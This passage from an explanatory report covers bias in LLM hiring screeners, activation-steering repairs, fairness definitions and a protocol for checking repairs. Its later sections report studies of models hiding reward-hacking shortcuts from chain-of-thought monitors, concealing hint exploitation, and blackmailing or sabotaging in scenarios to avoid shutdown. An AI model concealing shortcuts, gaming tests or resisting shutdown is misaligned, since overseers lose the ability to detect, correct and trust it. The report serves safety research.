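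The table shows the results with Meta's details, averaged over the four instructions. Positive gaps favour Black applicants.

| Model | Race gap, before → after (points) | All applicants accepted | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | +2.1 → −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | 75.7% → 75.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | +10.3 → +0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | 73.2% → 69.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +3.8 → +0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | 77.3% → 76.2% |
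| Mistral Small 24B | +11.6 → −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | 79.9% → 79.8% |

The repair clearly removed the large gaps, even though the directions came from artificial texts and the test used real résumés. But some individual instructions still produced larger gaps than the averages. With one, the repaired Gemma 3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points. Each instruction was tested on only about 220 pairs. If 5.8% of pairs received different decisions, a test of that size would reliably detect only gaps of about 4.5 points or more. Averaging over four instructions helps less than testing four times as many résumés would, so a gap of a point or two could remain.

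The repair also had the side effect of making Gemma 3 12B more lenient towards both groups. The model accepted 48% of White and 59% of Black applicants before the repair, and 67% of both afterwards. Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in acceptance rates in this setting primarily to the correction of the bias, but that cannot fully explain why both rates rose. An employer who wanted to keep the same number of interviews would have to set a new threshold and measure the gap again.

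Equal decisions also do not prove that the group signal is gone. Editing one direction removes information that a straight-line rule along that direction could use, but more complicated patterns may survive. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes a stricter check, in which one classifier is trained to recover the group from the edited activations and another to perform the original task. Their accuracy indicates how much group information remains and how much task information the edit destroyed.

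### Replications and contrary results

Later audits often found smaller gaps in the same direction. In Gao and colleagues' test, the 2023 model GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White-sounding names. Of the 13 newer models tested, nine significantly favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. The prompts in this test named the employer but did not describe its culture, which may explain why the gaps were smaller than when prompts included details about Meta. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in training after pretraining reversed the racial gap, but they did not test this.

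Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, reused Karvonen and Marks's résumés with seven models. A language model, rather than a person as in an interactive search, proposed details that might matter, and a program tested each on matched pairs. The tests found gaps of about 3 to 5 points in favour of women and Black applicants, though the models' reasoning rarely cited gender or race. In many other cases the reasoning did cite the tested detail, if only to dismiss it, so reading the reasoning is sometimes useful.

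The preference for women also appeared in Japanese. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, converted 60 résumés to the standard Japanese format and found the preference in four of five models. The average difference was small, 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to ignore name and gender lowered it to 0.14, a change that could be due to chance.

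Other studies report conflicting results. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found little or no name bias in four models, including for Indian surnames associated with protected castes. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) found bias against women and non-White candidates in six small open models. Women scored lower for jobs advertised with words like "competitive" and "dominant", and non-White candidates scored lower when the advertisement asked for "seamless cultural fit". The models rated how well a job suited each candidate, using profiles that stated gender or race outright, which real résumés seldom do.

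The direction of a bias can therefore change with the model, the signal and the wording of the job. A developer cannot correct for it by adding a fixed number of points to one group's scores, and has to test the complete system with the prompts it will receive.

### Tracing a stereotype to training examples

None of these hiring studies traced a gap to particular training data. In *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026) tried to do this for a related problem, a model's failure to refuse requests that stereotype religious and ethnic groups. Their method explains the behaviour with a simple formula, then estimates how each training example changes the formula.

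They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations of Llama 3.2 3B into latents, and selected 75 whose activity differed between harmful and harmless requests. They then fitted a weighted sum,

predicted refusal = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + … + w₇₅·x₇₅

where each x is a latent's activity and the prediction is the log-probability that the reply begins with "I can't". A positive weight means that an active latent goes with refusal, and a negative weight that it goes with compliance.

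A latent for describing religious and ethnic groups had one of the most negative weights, −3.14. The model refused only 32% of the 50 requests that activated this latent most strongly, compared with a baseline of 43%. Its safety training thus had a gap for requests of this kind.

To trace changes in the weights, Habibi and colleagues took 200 examples for supervised fine-tuning, half of them refusals. They simulated a single training step on each example, measured how it changed the latents' activity and the probability of refusal, and calculated the new weights from these two changes. The example that moved the religious and ethnic latent most towards refusal was a refusal to explain why someone cannot speak English. A refusal to write a story about killing a warthog also moved it towards refusal, although the request had nothing to do with religion or ethnicity.

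The team also used the method to find examples that mostly affected the wrong latents. After a person reviewed these, the team removed the ones judged to be misdirected and retrained the model. Its accuracy in refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was 84.0%, up from 79.5% when it was trained on all 200 examples. Before any of this fine-tuning, the model had scored 85.0% but refused only 74% of harmful requests, compared with 96% after the filtered training.

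This evidence is preliminary. The accuracy test had 200 prompts, so the gain was only nine answers, and it came from one training run. The team did not compare it with the effect of removing examples at random. The weighted sum predicted refusals correctly only 64% to 70% of the time, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been correct 50% to 68% of the time. A developer could in principle replace refusal with the log-probability of accepting an applicant, but nobody has shown that the method would find the source of a hiring bias.

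### Other details that reveal the group

Hoffstedde and colleagues tried a seemingly easier repair, removing the names, and nearly all of the gap disappeared. But their paired résumés differed only in the name, so removing it made the two versions identical and no real gap was possible. Removing names also had a side effect, as GPT-4o refused 42% of requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

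Real résumés contain clues to ethnicity and gender besides names. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to 100 nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. Models identified the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly from these details. Languages revealed ethnicity, and activities and hobbies revealed gender. Across 18 models, résumés with details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men tended to rank highest, and those with details associated with Malay and Indian women often ranked lowest.

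Karvonen and Marks tested one such clue by removing applicants' names and adding membership of a university's alumni network. Gemma 3 12B and Mistral favoured applicants linked to historically Black universities by an average of 7.6 points. After a repair built from other signals of race, Gemma favoured the other applicants by 2.2 points, and Mistral's gap fell to about one point. The repair therefore reduced a bias that remained after names were deleted, though the test covered only two pairs of universities.

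Some clues to an applicant's group are also qualifications. Speaking Mandarin may reveal an applicant's ethnicity and also help them serve customers. Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language, but an employer cannot always separate clues from qualifications. An edit that removes everything correlated with a group may also remove evidence of ability.

### Conflicting definitions of fairness

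Matched pairs test one idea of fairness, called counterfactual fairness. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, define a prediction as fair in this sense if it would stay the same when the person belonged to a different group. This can mean changing only the group label, which is all that swapping a name tests, or also changing whatever would have been different in that person's life, such as their school or career breaks.

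Other definitions compare whole groups. Under the four-fifths rule in American employment practice, as Kitahara and Yamaguchi explain, a selection rate below 80% of the majority group's is initial evidence of discrimination, and the employer must then justify the disparity. These definitions can conflict. A screener that accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 20% of unqualified ones, regardless of group, will select two groups at different rates if they differ in the share of applicants who are qualified.

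| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who are qualified | 60% | 40% |
| Applicants accepted | 56% | 44% |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Accepted applicants who are qualified | 86% | 73% |

The screener passes a matched-pair test and treats qualified applicants in both groups alike. But it fails the four-fifths rule, because 44 is only 79% of 56. An acceptance also means less for group B, whose accepted applicants are less often qualified. If q is the share of applicants who are qualified, t the share of those whom the screener accepts, and f the share of unqualified applicants it accepts, then the last row is

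q·t / (q·t + (1 − q)·f)

If t and f are the same for both groups, the share of accepted applicants who are qualified is higher for the group with the higher q, unless f is zero. So when the groups differ in qualifications, a screener that accepts some unqualified applicants cannot equalise both its error rates and this share. Accepting more applicants from group B could satisfy the four-fifths rule, but a screener that used group membership to do so would fail the matched-pair test.

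The reverse also happens. Given Meta's details, GPT-4o accepted 56% of White and 63% of Black applicants with the same résumés. This clear bias in matched pairs passes the four-fifths rule because 56 is about 90% of 63. The developer or employer has to choose a definition of bias before the repair, since measurement can't determine which one to use.

### Groups, languages and tasks

A repair that uses a direction for race or gender corrects only a bias that someone thought to measure. Karvonen and Marks used résumés from one industry, mostly without detailed job descriptions. They compared Black with White applicants and men with women, but did not test age or disability. According to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled in June 2026 that Workday, which sells screening software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against older workers as well as Black applicants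 and women. Testing each trait separately can also miss a bias against people with a combination of traits, such as the low rankings of Malay women in Singapore. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether directions estimated from their texts would work on applications in other languages.

In some tasks, ignoring the group would be a failure. The normal range for a liver test depends on a patient's sex, so a medical assistant that treated everyone as halfway between male and female could give dangerous advice. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore use "bias" for any systematic effect of a detail on decisions, and leave the question of whether the effect is unfair in that task to a later audit. Karvonen and Marks's edit doesn't change the weights, so a developer can switch it on for hiring requests and off for medical ones.

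## Checking that a repair is a repair

Editing Gemma 3 12B's activations closed its racial gap in hiring, but also made the model accept more applicants from both groups. A developer who measured only the gap would have missed this. Before calling a change a repair, the developer needs to answer four questions:

- Is the failure gone on new variants of the trigger?
- Did the right behaviour replace it, or a different mistake?
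- What did the change break?
- Could the improvement be due to chance, or would any similar disturbance have produced it?

### Five possible outcomes

*When Does Correction Become Repair?* (Li and Li, 2026) presents SAKIKO, a procedure for auditing repairs that steer a model's activations. Li and Li apply it to how agents decide, before acting, whether to call a tool, ask the user for missing information, answer directly or decline. Their main test is When2Call, a benchmark of 3,652 such choices with known right answers.

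Each repair targets particular errors, such as calling a tool when the model should have declined. A small classifier reads the activations and estimates whether the model is about to make one. If so, the program steers the model towards the right action; otherwise it leaves the decision unchanged. The classifier makes mistakes, so the program also steers some decisions that were already right.

SAKIKO sorts the results into five outcomes. The table gives the counts for Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, in the 293 cases where the classifier triggered steering.

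| Before steering | After steering | Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | The same wrong action | Still wrong | 47 |
| Wrong | The right action | Now right | 107 |
| Wrong | A different wrong action | Wrong in a new way | 46 |
| Right | The same right action | Still right | 41 |
| Right | A wrong action | Newly broken | 52 |

The usual summary is the net gain of 55, which is the 107 errors steering fixed minus the 52 correct decisions it broke. By McNemar's test, this is far more than chance would produce (the statistic is 18.3, against a threshold of 3.84). But the net gain doesn't show that steering broke 56% of the correct decisions it was applied to (52 of 93), or that another 46 errors turned into different errors.

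Li and Li illustrate the problem with an assistant that can search for flights. In three cases, steering makes the model ask the user for more information instead of calling the search tool. In the first, the user never named a departure city and the model had been about to invent one, so asking is right. In the second, the user wants something the tool cannot do, so searching and asking are both wrong and the model should decline. In the third, the request was complete, so steering replaces a correct search with a question that wastes the user's time.

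### How totals mislead

On another model, Qwen2.5 7B, steering made 92 corrections and 13 regressions, or one regression for every seven corrections. The Phi repair made one regression for every two corrections. Net gain understates this difference, because the Phi repair's net gain was still about 70% of the Qwen repair's 79.

Net gain can also stay steady while the number of decisions a repair breaks varies. Li and Li ran the Phi repair five times, sometimes with different settings. The net gain stayed between 53 and 67, but the number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52.

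The rate of damage depends on the denominator. Steering broke 52 correct decisions, which is 20% of the 264 correct decisions in the test but 56% of those that steering touched. The 20% figure describes the loss across all requests in the test, while a developer needs the 56% figure, the risk to a correct decision when steering switches on, to predict what will happen if the product starts to receive more requests that trigger steering. Steering still broke more than half of the correct decisions it touched when Li and Li made the classifier stricter by requiring 90% confidence.

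Two repairs can have nearly equal totals and still treat errors differently. On Qwen3 8B, Li and Li compared steering with a simpler method that directly adjusts the scores of the possible actions. Steering corrected 38 errors and the simpler method 37. But steering turned 14 other errors into new ones, compared with 21 for the simpler method. The target-hit rate is the share of changed errors that end at the right action:

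- Steering: 38 / (38 + 14) = 0.73
- Adjusting scores: 37 / (37 + 21) = 0.64

This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.19), so it does not show that steering is better. A larger test could settle the question, but only if it records which action the model chooses each time and offers more than two possible actions. With only two, a model that avoids the wrong action has to choose the right one.

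### Comparing the repair with random changes

Li and Li also steered three models with 59 random directions, at the same strength as the real one. For each model, they compared the corrections minus the errors that became different errors. No random direction matched the real one. The p-value is

(1 + number of random directions that do at least as well) / (1 + 59)

which comes to 1/60, or about 0.017. With 59 controls it cannot be any lower.

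This comparison matters because random changes often help. On Qwen2.5 7B, ten random directions had an average net gain of 25, and the best reached 50, probably because these models make so many errors on this benchmark that almost any change corrects some of them. On Mistral 7B, the direction meant to correct the errors had a net gain of 12, less than the reversed direction (19) and the average random direction (29). Without those comparisons, the gain of 12 would have looked like a modest success.

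### Promising results that failed the criteria

For their final tests, Li and Li wrote down ten criteria in advance. Among other things, more than half of the errors that changed had to change to the right action, and the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for that share also had to be above half. No more than 5% of all correct decisions could become wrong. Each test targeted a single error, in which the model called a tool when it should have declined.

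| | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of this type | 87 | 124 | 96 |
| Now right | 38 | 37 | 17 |
| Wrong in a new way | 14 | 27 | 10 |
| Target-hit rate | 73% | 58% | 63% |
| Correct decisions touched | 6 | 50 | 11 |
| Newly broken | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Verdict | Accepted | Declined | Declined |

The two Qwen3 models had almost identical net gains across the whole test, at 40 and 39. But the confidence interval for Qwen3 4B's target-hit rate was 46% to 70%, so new errors might have outnumbered corrections. Li and Li calculate that distinguishing a rate of 58% from 50% requires about 245 changed errors, and this test had 64. They declined to accept the result for lack of evidence, and a larger test might still show that the repair works.

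Even the accepted repair touched only six correct decisions, so the fact that it broke none of them does not establish that it rarely does damage. If steering broke 39% of such decisions, it would still have a 5% chance of breaking none out of six. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, Li and Li would have needed 59 touched decisions with none broken, or 93 with one broken. They acknowledge that none of their repairs meets this standard. After seeing the results, they kept the criterion they had fixed in advance, which measured damage as a share of all correct decisions, including those the repair did not touch.

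Fixed criteria can be arbitrary. An eighth model, Qwen3.5 9B, was excluded before any steering because it had 29 suitable examples and the minimum was 30. With a different random split of the data, it would have qualified 57% of the time. But looser criteria can let almost any result pass. When Li and Li applied several rules to nine sets of results, all nine passed if the only requirement was a positive net gain, and one passed under the full criteria.

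These figures come from small models and one benchmark, whose correct answers were generated automatically. SAKIKO also checks only which action an agent chooses, so it would not detect an agent that correctly decides to call a tool but calls it with the wrong details.

### Detecting an error without being able to correct it

Li and Li found that classifiers that recognise an error in the activations often do not show where to intervene. Their classifiers recognised errors about equally well at many layers, but the steering directions they computed at those layers ranged from useful to no better than noise.

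In the Qwen3 8B test, the classifier read layer 26 and the program steered at layer 21, and corrections outnumbered new errors by 24. When Li and Li added the same direction at layer 26, where the classifier could detect the error, the margin fell to five. They had computed the direction for layer 21, which may explain part of the drop. The model's action may also be largely fixed by the time it reaches layer 26, with the activations there mainly reflecting that choice.

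A developer can therefore use a probe's accuracy to judge whether a monitor could catch the error, but needs a separate test to find out whether a repair at the same place will work.

### When the failure only becomes harder to see

A change can also lower the measured failure rate by hiding the failure. Such concealment can look exactly like a repair on the original test.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes such a case. To estimate the effect of training directly on a model's chain of thought, Google analysed an existing run that used this method. During the run, words related to shortcuts (ways to earn a high reward without doing the task properly) became 61% less common in the model's reasoning. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was going away.

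In the solutions themselves, however, features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126 for example, the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

In a comparable run without direct training on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any released model. Google's policy, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, is to avoid training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

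If a model hides its reasoning, developers lose one of the best places to look for this failure. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, found that reading an agent's chain of thought can reveal shortcuts far more effectively than reading only its actions and outputs. The same paper reports that a light penalty on the reasoning can make agents both more capable and better behaved. So a penalty does not always lead to concealment, but a developer cannot tell from the reasoning alone whether the agent has stopped taking shortcuts or is hiding them.

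A second experiment shows that an attempted repair can worsen concealment. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues gave models questions with misleading hints, such as "a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A", then used reinforcement learning to reward the hinted wrong answer. Afterwards, 88% of responses exploited the hint without admitting it. This figure rose to 99% when the team trained the model to resist such hints before reinforcement learning, and fell to 6% when they instead trained it to admit that a hint had influenced it.

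Training a model to admit when a hint influenced its answer does not stop it from following the hint. Models trained this way with reinforcement learning acknowledged the influence up to 94% of the time, which lets a monitor count the failures. Developers can then use those counts as a reliable measure of whether a later repair works.

### Training on the test

Even without a chain of thought, a model can conceal bad behavior by learning to avoid it only in situations that resemble the test.

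*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem. In fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The team concluded that this happened mainly because safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and did not cover tool use.

Claude Sonnet 4 was first trained on about 10,000 scenarios much like the test, each with a response that resisted the temptation. Its average failure rate on three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) fell only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also explained the ethical reasons for the choice lowered the rate to about 3%, and using nearly three times as much of this data lowered it to about 1%.

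Anthropic also ran a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, and the training brought no improvement on it. A developer with only the other tests would have declared success. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer.

Broader training carried over better. The team wrote conversations in which the user, instead of the AI, faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude's replies followed its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave and why. With 3 million tokens of these conversations, about 1/28 the size of the largest test-like dataset, the model did as well on the original tests and had the best overall score on the audit. The quality of the replies was crucial. Without the step in which Claude revised each reply against the constitution, the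 failure rate was 19%.

In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories specifically targeted blackmail. In related tests, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Anthropic's released models fit the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the broader training. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

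Kutasov and colleagues still recommend direct training for narrow faults, such as a weakness to one jailbreak. They caution that they do not fully understand why the broader methods work, that they ran most experiments on smaller models, and that their audit covers a limited set of failures.

### A retest protocol

The following protocol combines these precautions. The example is a chatbot that agrees with users' false beliefs.

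1. **Set aside triggers before starting the repair.** Random rewordings of the training prompts are too similar to them. The developer should hold back whole categories, such as all medical questions or all conversations in which the user gets angry. At least one test should differ in kind from the training data, as Anthropic's audit did. Nobody should use its results to adjust the repair, because it would then become part of the training.

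2. **Build a regression set.** It should include cases close to the trigger where the old behaviour was right, such as users whose beliefs are true. It also needs tests of general ability, since relabelling OLMo 2's preference data lowered its mathematics score and repeated weight edits can ruin a model while the edits themselves still appear to work. The developer records each case before and after the repair and counts all five outcomes. A chatbot that stops agreeing with a false belief but refuses to discuss it is wrong in a new way.

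3. **Make matched random changes.** For steering, this means random directions of the same strength. For data removal, it means removing the same number of random examples, and for fine-tuning, training for as long on unrelated conversations. Several random versions are better than one, because they show how much the results vary by chance.

4. **Fix the criteria and the sample sizes in advance.** Suppose the developer will accept a repair only if it makes the chatbot wrongly contradict fewer than 2% of users who are right. Even with no such contradictions, showing this with 95% confidence takes about 150 test conversations. The criteria should apply to the ends of the confidence intervals as well as to the averages, and should state what happens if the evidence is inconclusive.

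5. **Measure the behaviour itself.** The developer should check whether the chatbot endorsed the false belief, whatever its chain of thought says about flattery. If the training penalised anything that a monitor reads, the developer needs another measure that the training could not influence. A drop in one measure and a rise in the other suggests concealment.

6. **Keep measuring after release.** A method like Deployment Simulation can estimate the new failure rate beforehand, but users will bring requests that no test included. The developer should apply the same judge to random samples of conversations from before and after the release, and have people check some of its verdicts. Reading only the conversations that the old monitor flags would miss a failure that has changed its form.
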